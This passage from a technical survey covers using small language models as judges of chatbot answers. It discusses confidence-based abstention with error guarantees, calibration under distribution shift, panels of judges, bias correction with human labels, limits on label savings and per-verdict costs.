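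Each judge's threshold needs its own calibration. GPT-3.5 judges only the pairs that Mistral skipped, which tend to be harder, so the researchers set its threshold on the skipped calibration pairs. They also split δ, the allowance for bad luck, equally among the three judges. Certifying 90% agreement for a judge then requires 33 accepted pairs without a disagreement, because 0.9³³ is the first power of 0.9 below 0.033.

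On Chatbot Arena with an 80% agreement target, the cascade gave verdicts on 79.1% of pairs, and Mistral and GPT-3.5 decided 88.1% of those. The target was not demanding, since GPT-4 agreed with about 78% of the votes when it judged every pair. The table shows results for stricter targets and other data. Each judge's share is a percentage of the pairs that received a verdict, and the last column shows how often the cascade met its target in 1,000 random splits into calibration and test pairs.

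| Human labels | Target agreement | Coverage | Mistral-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Target met |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 63.2% | 23.7% | 58.8% | 17.5% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J test set | 80% | 42.6% | 49.3% | 21.8% | 28.9% | 90.2% |
| TL;DR summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 28.3% | 28.2% | 43.5% | 90.8% |

At these targets, Mistral-7B decided about 15% of all the Arena pairs, 21% of the Auto-J pairs and 16% of the summaries, which is less than its share of the covered pairs. GPT-3.5, a proprietary model, decided most of the covered Arena pairs.

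Coverage on Auto-J's test set is low because 27% of its labels are ties, which the judges could not choose. If every accepted tie counted as an error, ties could make up no more than a fifth of the accepted pairs, so the cascade must have skipped at least two thirds of the ties.

Jung and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B alone, with a threshold tuned to the calibration set and no safety margin. It covered none of the Arena pairs at 85% agreement, 12.1% of the Auto-J pairs at 80% and 5.6% of the summaries at 90%. Mistral covered more in the cascade, even though the cascade used a stricter test and any threshold that passes it must also pass the simple one. The single-judge tests must therefore have used a different measure of confidence, presumably the raw probability. If so, Simulated Annotators raised Mistral's coverage of the Arena pairs at 85% agreement from none to about one in seven.

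The cascade can also work without GPT-4. A cascade of Mistral-7B, the larger open-weight Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-3.5 covered 68.3% of Arena pairs at 80% agreement. The original cascade covered 77.6% when it simulated one annotator instead of five, which takes less computation. This change lowers coverage only slightly, from 63.2% to 60.9% at the 85% target.

### SCOPE and a single small judge

SCOPE, the method by Badshah and colleagues, uses one judge and needs only two readings of each pair. It starts from the probability p̄ that the judge prefers a given answer, averaged over both answer orders, and converts it into an uncertainty score called entropy:

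s = −[p̄ ln p̄ + (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄)]

The score is highest, at 0.69, when p̄ is 0.5, and falls to 0.20 when p̄ is 0.95. Suppose a judge gives 95% probability to whichever answer comes first. Each answer then gets 0.95 in one order and 0.05 in the other, which average to 0.5, so SCOPE treats the judge as having no preference. With two answers, entropy ranks pairs by confidence in the same way as the average probability of the favoured answer, so any advantage comes from averaging the two orders and not from the entropy formula.

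The table shows how well different confidence measures separated Qwen2.5-7B's correct verdicts from its errors. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Confidence measure | AUROC, MT-Bench | AUROC, Chatbot Arena |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A number the judge states in its reply | 0.497 | 0.477 |
| Share of five repeated verdicts that agree | 0.413 | 0.446 |
| Share of five simulated annotators that agree | 0.594 | 0.646 |
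| Probability in one order | 0.658 | 0.709 |
| Probability averaged over both orders | 0.685 | 0.711 |

Neither asking the judge to state its confidence nor asking it the same question five times gave useful information. Averaging over both answer orders helped on MT-Bench but made little difference on the Arena. Simulated Annotators did worse than the plain probability here, unlike in Jung and colleagues' tests, perhaps because this version counted votes instead of averaging probabilities.

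To set the threshold, SCOPE adds up a score for the accepted calibration pairs. With an error limit of 10%, each correct verdict contributes −0.1 and each wrong one +0.9, and the total must be −1 or less. If there are k errors among n accepted pairs, this means

k ≤ 0.1n − 1

So 100 accepted pairs may contain at most nine errors, and ten accepted pairs are enough if they contain no errors. The −1 leaves room for the next, unseen pair, which can add at most 0.9. SCOPE then uses the loosest threshold that meets the condition.

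Jung and colleagues' rule for a single judge allows five errors in 100 where SCOPE allows nine. SCOPE can allow more because its guarantee is weaker. It keeps the error rate within 10% on average over many possible calibration sets, but the rate may exceed 10% with the particular set a developer has. With Skywork-Critic, a specialist judge based on Llama-3.1-8B, the measured error rate on MT-Bench averaged 9.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the rates followed a bell curve, nearly half of the runs exceeded 10%. A developer who will calibrate once and rely on the result for months may prefer the stricter rule.

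The next table gives SCOPE's coverage at the 10% limit, with ties excluded.

| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| Skywork-Critic (8B) | 38.0% | 99.6% | 39.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.4% | 89.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2% | 98.3% | 55.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.3% | 93.5% | 58.3% |

On MT-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B trails Llama-3.1-70B by three points in agreement when both must judge every pair, but it covers less than half as many pairs at the 10% limit. Llama's confidence separates its good verdicts from its bad ones more reliably. Two judges with nearly the same agreement rate can therefore differ greatly in usefulness when they are allowed to abstain.

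Training as a judge helped Skywork-Critic most on RewardBench, where almost all of its verdicts could be accepted. On the Arena, it covered slightly fewer comparisons than Qwen2.5-7B, which was not trained as a judge.

Coverage depends heavily on the error limit. Qwen2.5-7B covered 1.8% of MT-Bench pairs at a 5% limit, 55.6% at 15% and 80.2% at 20%. On JudgeBench, where the judge must work out which answer is correct, it covered only 2.3% at the 10% limit. Selective evaluation stops a 7B model from giving hundreds of verdicts little better than guesses on such problems, but it doesn't make the model useful for them.

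Badshah and colleagues also ran Jung and colleagues' method on MT-Bench at the same limit. With Qwen2.5-7B, it covered 22.6% of pairs, close to SCOPE's 24.6%. With the three larger judges, it covered 17% to 20%, compared with 50% to 54% for SCOPE. The comparison favours SCOPE because its guarantee is weaker. The version of Simulated Annotators tested also had only three levels of confidence, rather than the original's continuous scale, which left few thresholds to choose from.

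### Choosing from more than two answers

Developers often want the best of ten or twenty answers instead of the better of two. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that the judge's confidence then becomes a poor predictor of human preference. The judge has to divide its probability among more answers, several of which may be nearly as good as the best, so a high probability for one of them is weaker evidence that people would choose it.

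Their method first produces a shortlist. For each calibration item, the researchers find where the answer people preferred falls in the judge's ranking. If it is among the top three for about 90% of items, the shortlist contains the top three. The judge then picks the highest-scoring answer on the shortlist if its score is far enough ahead of the next one, and abstains otherwise. The researchers set the required lead using the same binomial bound and strict-to-loose testing as in the two-answer method.

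If each step has a 10% error limit, the two together guarantee 81% agreement (0.9 × 0.9). This also assumes that the shortlist does not miss the preferred answer more often on items where the judge has a clear favourite. The researchers' data support this assumption, but the method does not ensure it.

When choosing among ten answers, Llama-3-8B covered 40% of Arena items and met the 81% target in about 94% of runs. On TL;DR, it covered 45% of items and met the target in about 95% of runs. The two-answer method, applied directly to ten answers, covered 30% of Arena items and 35% of TL;DR items, and met the target in only 58% and 63% of runs. A cascade of Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters covered 78% of the TL;DR items, and the 7B model decided 38% of those.

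These coverage figures need an explanation before anyone relies on them. On TL;DR, Llama-3-8B agreed with people on 86% of the items it accepted, and those agreements made up 38.7% of all items. Yet when it had to judge every item, it agreed with people on only 36%. It can't have made more correct choices among the accepted items than among all items unless the second step corrected some of its choices, and that step is described as keeping the judge's original choice. The same discrepancy occurs on the other three datasets and with both of the larger judges in the comparison.

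### Which pairs the judge skips

All these guarantees apply only to accepted pairs. A developer can't ignore the skipped pairs, because they are not a random sample. In Jung and colleagues' sample of 600 Arena pairs with three to five new votes each, people agreed less on the pairs the cascade skipped. The majority answer received 81.5% of the votes on those pairs, compared with 90.2% on the pairs the cascade accepted at a 90% target.

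The difference is larger than it looks, because random voting would give the majority answer 75% of the votes on average among three people, and 69% among five. The skipped pairs therefore include many on which people had no strong shared preference. They hardly differed from the other pairs in the relative length of the answers or in how many words the answers shared, so the cascade wasn't just skipping pairs whose answers looked alike.

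This is reassuring for a developer worried about losing clear cases, but it also means that sending the skipped pairs to a human annotator will often produce a label that the next annotator would dispute. For factual answers, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) explores another option, in which an uncertain judge searches the web and tries again, and abstains only if it is still unsure. The study sets a limit on the error rate among the verdicts the judge gives.

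Even when the judge agrees with human annotators on the accepted pairs, its verdicts can be wrong. In one of Jung and colleagues' examples, a user asks who Nicola Tesla is. One reply is a confident paragraph that refers to Tesla as "she", and the other just says "A great electrical engineer". Mistral-7B and all the annotators preferred the paragraph. This counts as a success for the cascade, because it is calibrated to match human preferences.

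Neither the cascade nor SCOPE controls the error rate within particular groups of pairs, such as those where people chose the shorter answer.

### When the calibration set differs from the new pairs

The guarantees assume that the calibration pairs and the new pairs come from the same source. But developers often calibrate on answers from existing chatbots and then judge a new one. Jung and colleagues simulated this by splitting the Arena data so that no chatbot appeared in both halves. The cascade still met an 85% target in 91% of runs, though coverage fell from 63.2% to 55.4%.

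This is encouraging but not a demanding test, since the requests came from the same website and the chatbots from the same period. A threshold set using chatbots from 2023 may not work for those from 2026, whose mistakes are harder to see.

Badshah and colleagues made a larger change by calibrating on one benchmark and testing on another. When they set Qwen2.5-7B's threshold for a 10% error limit on RewardBench, which has easier pairs, its error rate was 14.9% on Chatbot Arena and 15.7% on MT-Bench. A threshold set on MT-Bench's harder pairs gave an error rate of 4.9% on RewardBench, but it cut coverage there from 59% to 35%, discarding good verdicts.

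A confidence threshold chosen on a mix of easy and hard pairs can still work poorly on the hard ones. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) built cascades that pass doubtful pairs to GPT-6 Astra, a frontier judge of 2026. One cascade began with an open-weight Skywork reward model with eight billion parameters and kept its choice if its scores for the two answers differed by at least 4. The researchers chose this threshold on 96 pairs, two thirds of them from RewardBench. On new RewardBench pairs, the cascade was 2.8 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone. On JudgeBench, it was 6.7 points less accurate, although the small model decided only a third of the pairs.

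*JEV-as-a-Judge* mainly studies JEV, a proprietary service that returns probabilities without any text. In simulations with JEV as the first judge, choosing a confidence threshold from about 100 labelled pairs without a safety margin carried a 45% risk that accuracy would fall more than two points below GPT-6's. Adding a margin and setting a separate threshold for each kind of task cut the risk to below 1%.

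A well-chosen threshold can still fail if the judge is confidently wrong. When JEV was at least 90% confident, 1.5% of its verdicts were wrong if the better answer was also the more elaborate one, compared with 7.9% if the worse answer was more elaborate. Small judges may be even more vulnerable because misleading answers fool them easily. The threshold will not protect against these errors if the calibration set contains few pairs in which the worse answer is more elaborate.

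### How many labels, and how clean

SCOPE judges fewer pairs when the calibration set is small, but it still keeps errors within its limit. With 50 labelled Arena pairs, Qwen2.5-7B judged 25.9% of new pairs at the 10% error limit. That share rose to 37.5% with 200 labels and 43.4% with 1,000. A developer can start with a small sample and add labels later if too many pairs go unjudged.

Label errors do more damage. When Badshah and colleagues flipped 5% of the Arena calibration labels at random, Qwen2.5-7B's coverage fell from 43.4% to 13.6%, and with 10% flipped it fell to 1.0%. A flipped label makes a correct verdict look wrong, which uses up the error allowance. With 10% flipped, even a perfect judge would appear wrong on a tenth of the pairs. The error rate on clean test labels also fell, so noisy labels made the judge too cautious rather than unreliable.

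The same reasoning applies to Chatbot Arena, where noise in single votes may limit even a perfect judge of majority preference to about 85% agreement. To reach 90%, such a judge would have to skip the more disputed pairs. Low coverage at that target is partly due to divided opinion among voters, which a better judge would not change.

### A retest that missed its targets

Jung and colleagues met their targets in just over 90% of runs, as the theory predicts. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, repeated the method with open-weight judges and did not match that result. Their cascade ran from Mistral-7B through Llama-3-70B to GPT-OSS-120B, with an 85% target. It met the target in 74% of runs on Chatbot Arena, 73% on AlpacaEval, 59% on TL;DR and 37% on HH-RLHF, a set of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. A cascade with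 Llama-3-8B first and Qwen2.5-72B in the middle met it in at least 90% of runs on Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval, but in only 74% on TL;DR and 47% on HH-RLHF.

Jin and colleagues blame the assumption that agreement rises steadily with confidence, which often failed in their data. This explanation is doubtful because the strict-to-loose procedure stops at the first threshold that fails, so its protection against a bad threshold doesn't depend on that assumption. If confidence were a poor guide, the procedure should stop early and cover fewer pairs, yet still meet its target in 90% of runs. Sampling noise in the test pairs could account for a small shortfall, but hardly for 37%. The runs may have departed from the procedure, for instance by continuing past a failed threshold. The same objection applies to Li, Zhou and colleagues' explanation of why the two-answer method failed on ten answers.

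As a remedy, Jin and colleagues train a small neural network to predict when the judge will agree with people. Its inputs are the judge's probabilities under every combination of each simulated annotator's examples. Five annotators with five examples each give 155 combinations, so the judge must be run 155 times on each new pair. The network also needs about 3,000 additional training examples for each dataset. With this network, the Mistral cascade met its target in 43% to 82% of runs, which was better than before on all four datasets but still below 90%.

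A developer can guard against the shortfall, whatever its cause, by setting aside labelled pairs that are not used to choose the threshold. If the judge accepts 200 of these pairs and agrees with people on 170, its agreement is 85%, with a margin of error of about five points. A sample of this size is large enough to reveal a serious failure, but too small to confirm a target to within a point or two.

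## Combining many verdicts into model rankings

Most developers use a judge to find out which chatbot people prefer overall, so its verdicts on single pairs of answers matter only as evidence of that. A judge that gets a quarter of the pairs wrong can still identify the preferred chatbot, provided its errors don't favour either one.

### How errors cancel out

Suppose people prefer model X's answer to model Y's on 60% of requests, and a judge picks the answer people prefer 70% of the time, whichever model wrote it. The judge reports a win for X when X's answer is better and it judges correctly (0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of pairs), or when Y's answer is better and it errs (0.4 × 0.3 = 12%). X's reported win rate is 54%, which is too low but still puts X ahead. For a true win rate θ and an accuracy a, the reported win rate is

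p = aθ + (1 − a)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ recovers the true win rate:

θ = (p − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1) = (0.54 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 0.60

The errors do make X's lead harder to detect. It takes about 620 verdicts to put X's 54% win rate two standard errors above 50%, whereas without errors X would win 60% and 96 verdicts would be enough. A small judge can easily produce the extra verdicts.

### Errors that favour one model

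Suppose people prefer model X's answer in 60% of pairs, but model Y writes longer answers and the judge is biased toward length. The judge agrees with people on 80% of the pairs where they prefer Y's answer, but on only 60% of the pairs where they prefer X's. X's reported win rate is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 44%, so the worse model appears to win even though the judge agrees with people on 68% of all pairs. A careful developer would draw no conclusion from 100 pairs, where the margin of error is about ten points, but would confidently choose the wrong model with 10,000 pairs, where it is one point.

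Putting the overall accuracy of 68% into the formula makes the estimate worse, at 33%. The correction has to use separate accuracies, q₁ for pairs where X's answer is better and q₀ for pairs where Y's is:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With q₁ = 0.6 and q₀ = 0.8, this gives 60% again. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied it to the win rates of six early chatbots on Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They estimated the two accuracies from a tenth of the human-labelled pairs. The correction reduced the average bias for all six models, but the 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar strength.

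The intervals are wide partly because the formula divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1. In the example this is 0.4, so an error in the numerator becomes 2.5 times as large. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against estimating the judge's accuracies once and reusing them for every model, because the judge may err differently on, for example, a wordy chatbot's answers than on a terse one's.

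*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that adjusting the verdicts for length helps only when people don't share the judge's preference for longer text. On SummEval, where people gave longer summaries higher scores, the adjustment lowered the judge's success at identifying the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43.

### Rank correlation with human ratings

Salinas and colleagues tested how well Qwen2.5 judges of different sizes could rank 26 models. Each judge compared every model's answers to 250 requests with those of a fixed baseline model, and the average verdict became the model's score. The researchers then calculated Spearman's correlation between these scores and the models' ratings from human votes on Chatbot Arena.

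| Judge size (parameters) | Rank correlation | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 3 billion | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| 7 billion | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 32 billion | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 72 billion | 0.88 | 0.07 |

The rank correlations of 0.83 for the 7B judge and 0.88 for the 72B judge are too uncertain to tell apart, although the larger judge matched five more votes in every hundred. Because rank correlation separated the judges poorly, Salinas and colleagues used per-pair agreement to tune their own judges. They also report that judges smaller than 7B ranked the models no better than a rule that always chooses the longer answer. A correlation of about 0.8 was evidently not hard to achieve with these models.

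The length rule did worse in a second test, which used 20 models and Arena-Hard's 500 difficult requests. The standard deviations measure how much each result varied when the researchers resampled the models.

| Judge | Rank correlation | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longer answer wins | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Tuned open judge, under 10 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| Tuned open judge, up to 32 billion | 0.93 | 0.05 |
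| Tuned open judge, up to 72 billion | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

The small judge trailed GPT-4-1106 by 0.09, and the medium judge surprisingly led the large one. Both differences are within the uncertainty. With only 20 models, this test can show that a judge is much better than the length rule, but it can't reliably rank the good judges.

### Why close rivals are harder to rank

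A high rank correlation can hide serious mistakes at the top of the list. Without ties, Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose a judge ranks 20 models perfectly except that it reverses the top five. The best model drops to fifth place and the fifth-best comes first, but Σd² is only 40 and the correlation is still 0.97.

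When 20 models differ widely in strength, most pairs of them are easy to rank. If one model truly wins 90% of the time, a judge with 70% accuracy picks it 66% of the time, and a fair amount of bias wouldn't reverse that lead. If the true win rate is 52%, the same judge picks the better model 50.8% of the time. Detecting that lead would take more than 15,000 comparisons, and a style preference that shifted the result one percentage point toward the weaker model would reverse it. Developers often face this second case because they want to compare a chatbot with its previous version or its nearest competitor.

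In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show that if a judge agrees with people at a rate r on every model, it can still overestimate or underestimate a model's score by as much as 1 − r. The judge is therefore certain to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 30 points for a judge with 85% agreement. This worst case is rare in practice, but leading models often differ by only a few points, and guaranteeing their order would require agreement above 99%.

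Dorner and colleagues also describe how a judge can reverse a ranking when the models are better than it is. Suppose a judge answers 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a developer uses its answers as the answer key. Model A gets the same 84 right plus four more, and model B gets the same 84 right plus ten more. B is better, with 94 correct answers to A's 88, but the key marks each extra correct answer as wrong, so A scores 96 and B scores 90. When they used Llama-3-70B's answers to score the ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the ranking was badly out of order, though not fully reversed. A similar problem arises with preferences if a small judge can't detect what makes a new model's answers better.

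Letting the judge abstain when it is unsure, as in a cascade, can introduce another bias. If the judge abstains more often on pairs that one model wins, that model's win rate on the remaining pairs will be too low.

### Panels of judges

Several small judges can vote on each pair. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. With nine such judges, it is right 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is no better than a single judge.

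Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, built a panel of judges from three model families: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In three tests, the judges decided whether an answer to a factual question matched a reference answer, and the researchers pooled their verdicts by vote. In a fourth, the judges graded answers to Arena-Hard requests, and the researchers averaged the grades to rank the models that wrote the answers. The table gives agreement with human annotators on the factual questions as Cohen's kappa, and agreement with Chatbot Arena's ranking as Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

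| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Arena-Hard ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.667 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.676 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.722 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.730 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.778 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all four tests, but its lead over its best member was small, and on HotpotQA it scored slightly below Haiku. GPT-4's low score on Natural Questions was partly due to the prompt. Telling GPT-4 not to "overthink" raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725. The ranking result also depends on few models. If the ranking covered the nine models the study describes, the panel ordered about 32 of the 36 pairs correctly, compared with 30 for GPT-4.

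Pooling verdicts works best against biases that differ between judges. GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second on Arena-Hard, although human votes put it fourth. On one set of factual questions, each judge in the panel gave its own answers higher scores than the other judges gave them. Adding two judges from other model families reduces the effect of this bias, but it can't remove a preference for long answers that all three share.

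Shared errors turn out to be common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, label items that 100 people had also labelled. In the main test, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

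n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth only 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of these items, barely more than its best member (71.8%) and well below the 94% predicted for independent judges. Its unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. In pairwise comparison on RewardBench, the panel scored 92.7%, below the best single judge's 95.5%. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped, because errors were almost as strongly correlated between model families as within them. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation.

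Kohli needed human labels to identify the best judge, so the comparison is less discouraging for a developer without labels, whom a panel protects from relying on one bad judge. Neither study tested a panel of 7B models (Command R alone has 35 billion parameters). But small judges can also share preferences, as Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B did in Tiwari's test.

### Weighting judges by estimated reliability

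A simple vote counts a poor judge as much as a good one. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimate each judge's reliability and each model's quality together, using only the judges' verdicts. They assume that judge k prefers model i to model j with probability

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

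where sᵢ and sⱼ are the models' quality scores and γₖ is the judge's sensitivity to the difference. A judge with γ = 0 chooses at random. In one pool of eight judges, Qwen2.5-7B had an estimated γ of 1.42, the much larger Kimi K2 Thinking had 3.51, and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had only 0.05. If two models' scores differ by 0.5, the better one wins 67% of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts, 85% of Kimi's and 51% of the distilled model's. The fitting procedure finds the scores and sensitivities that make the observed verdicts most likely, which gives verdicts from insensitive judges little influence.

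With ten judges and 20 models from Chatbot Arena, weighting raised the Spearman rank correlation with human votes from 0.970 to 0.996. GPT-4 moved from third place to first, as most observers at the time would have expected. However, its score was only 0.003 above Claude-v1's, far less than the uncertainty in either score. In the pool of eight judges, six of them weak, the correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.92. That result is weaker evidence of agreement with human preferences, because the reference was the method's own ranking from the full data.

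In simulations, ranking models with an unweighted method, which ignores differences between judges, produced biased scores. As the number of verdicts grew, the method's confidence intervals narrowed around those scores and contained the true scores less and less often.

The weights measure how well a judge fits the ranking that the verdicts jointly imply, so they can't show whether that ranking matches what people want. If most of the judges prefer long answers, a judge that shares this preference will look more reliable than one that doesn't. The method also assumes that the judges err independently once quality and sensitivity are accounted for, which Kohli's results make doubtful. When Kohli weighted judges by their accuracy, the panel's verdicts on individual items barely improved.

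### Correcting a cheap judge with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of human labels to measure the judge's average error and subtract it. The estimated win rate is

θ̂ = (judge's win rate on unlabelled pairs) + (human win rate − judge's win rate on labelled pairs)

Suppose the biased judge from the earlier example gives X a win rate of 44% on 10,000 unlabelled pairs. On 200 other pairs with human labels, people choose X 118 times (59%) and the judge chooses X 86 times (43%). The judge underrates X by 16 points on these pairs. Adding 16 points to 44% gives a corrected win rate of 60%, and the developer can make this correction without knowing why the judge underrates X.

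The labelled pairs have to be the same kind as the unlabelled ones. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula with two accuracies because it still works if X wins more often in the labelled sample than elsewhere, provided the accuracies stay the same. But that formula uses the labels only to estimate the judge's accuracies, which can waste information. When the two accuracies are equal, they must exceed about 85% before the corrected estimate is more precise than a count of the human labels. None of the seven judges Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier dataset.

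Prediction-powered inference avoids this waste by giving the judge less weight when its verdicts track the human labels poorly. With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than one from the human labels alone. But a ranking based on few labels is still uncertain. In *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), labelling 5% of the items gave a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true ranking on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.89. To reflect such uncertainty, *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (2024) gives each model a set of possible ranks, such as second to fifth, instead of a single position.

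### How many labels a judge can save

However many verdicts the judge gives, the saving in human labels has a limit. Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method of this kind can make a set of human labels worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many, where ρ is now the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels on individual pairs. For two evenly matched models, with no ties and a judge that errs equally in both directions, ρ is 2a − 1, where a is the agreement rate. The limit then works out as follows.

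| Judge's agreement with human labels | Most that 1,000 labels can be worth |
| --- | --- |
| 70% | 1,190 |
| 75% | 1,333 |
| 80% | 1,563 |
| 85% | 1,961 |
| 90% | 2,778 |

Qwen2.5-7B agreed with about 75% of decided Arena votes and Llama-3.1-70B with about 80%. A developer with 1,000 human votes could therefore get at most the precision of 1,333 votes by adding the smaller model's verdicts, or about 1,560 by adding the larger model's. Newer judges don't necessarily agree with people more often. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.3% of the labels in a collection of human preferences. If none of those labels were ties, adding GPT-5.2's verdicts to 1,000 of them would give at most the precision of about 1,160 labels.

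The main theorem by Dorner and colleagues shows that if a judge's agreement rate is no higher than the evaluated model's own score, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the judge can at most double the effective number of labels. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge is right about 90% of both the correct and the incorrect answers. The judge rejects 90 of the 100 incorrect answers but also 90 of the 900 correct ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. ρ² is then 0.39, and 1,000 labels combined with the judge's verdicts give at most the precision of about 1,640 labels alone.

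When chatbots are compared in pairs, a model's score is its win rate, so the theorem applies only if that win rate is at least as high as the judge's agreement rate. For evenly matched models, a judge with 90% agreement could more than double the value of the labels. A gain that large is unlikely on Chatbot Arena, where noise in the votes may limit even a perfect judge of majority preference to about 85% agreement. With such a judge, 1,000 votes would be as useful as 1,961 votes without one.

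In practice the savings were usually smaller. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the value of the labels nearly doubled for some models but did not fully double for any. On MMLU it more than doubled only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its final choices improved the savings on MMLU, and those probabilities are already available to anyone running an open 7B model. Larger savings are also possible on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

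### Ranking a new model with old human votes

Prediction-powered inference needs fresh human labels for each new model. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, ANCHOR, that reuses existing labels. It compares past human votes with a judge's past verdicts to estimate how strongly the judge responds to differences in human ratings and how features such as length and formatting affect its verdicts. It then estimates a new model's human rating from the judge's verdicts alone.

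In simulations with 8,000 past comparisons, about 30% of them made by people, ANCHOR had a typical error of 0.095 on the rating scale with 500 new verdicts from judges. Using 150 new human votes instead gave an error of 0.177. The simulated judges behaved exactly as ANCHOR assumes, which favours it, but ANCHOR also had the lowest rating error of the methods compared on real Chatbot Arena data.

ANCHOR depends on the judge treating the new model's answers as it treated older ones, apart from differences in the measured features. A new model that is better in a way the judge can't detect would be rated too low. More verdicts from the judge also can't replace the human votes that set the rating scale. If every human rating doubled and the judge's sensitivity halved, the judge's verdicts would be the same, so only human votes can show how far apart the models are.

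## What small judges cost and save

Labelling a million pairs of answers by hand would cost about $750,000, assuming one vote per pair, three minutes per vote and the $15 an hour that Jung and colleagues paid their annotators. GPT-4 could have judged the same pairs for around $50,000 in 2024, and a well-prompted small judge for about $210 in 2025. Supporters of small judges argue that savings this large make up for some loss of agreement with human preferences.

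The cost argument for small judges has weakened because the cheapest proprietary models now cost about as much per verdict as a 7B model. Checking a judge against human labels also costs the same whatever its size.

### Prices in 2025

The best price comparison comes from Salinas and colleagues, who ran open models on rented graphics cards. The smaller models ran on a card costing $0.99 an hour and the largest on one costing $2.79. They calculated a price of about $0.12 per million tokens for Qwen2.5-7B and $0.58 for Qwen2.5-72B, based on how many tokens each model processed in an hour. (Their paper gives these prices per thousand tokens, but only "per million" fits the rest of their figures.) For GPT-4, they used another team's estimate that judging one model's answers to Arena-Hard's 500 requests costs $25.

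| Judge | 1,000 verdicts | A million verdicts | Agreement with Arena votes, ties kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longer answer wins | Free | Free | 42% |
| Tuned open judge, under 10 billion parameters | $0.21 | $210 | 45% |
| Tuned open judge, up to 32 billion | $0.48 | $480 | 47% |
| Tuned open judge, up to 72 billion | $0.48 | $480 | 49% |
| GPT-4o mini with Arena-Hard's prompt | $1.20 | $1,200 | 50% |
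| PandaLM-7B | $6.00 | $6,000 | 38% |
| JudgeLM-7B | $8.60 | $8,600 | 42% |
| GPT-4 with Arena-Hard's prompt | About $50 | About $50,000 | Not measured |

On a million pairs, the small judge adds three points of agreement over the free length rule, at $70 per point. The large judge adds four more points for another $270, or about $68 per point. GPT-4o mini adds one more point for another $720, but that gain is uncertain because each score has a standard error of about one point.

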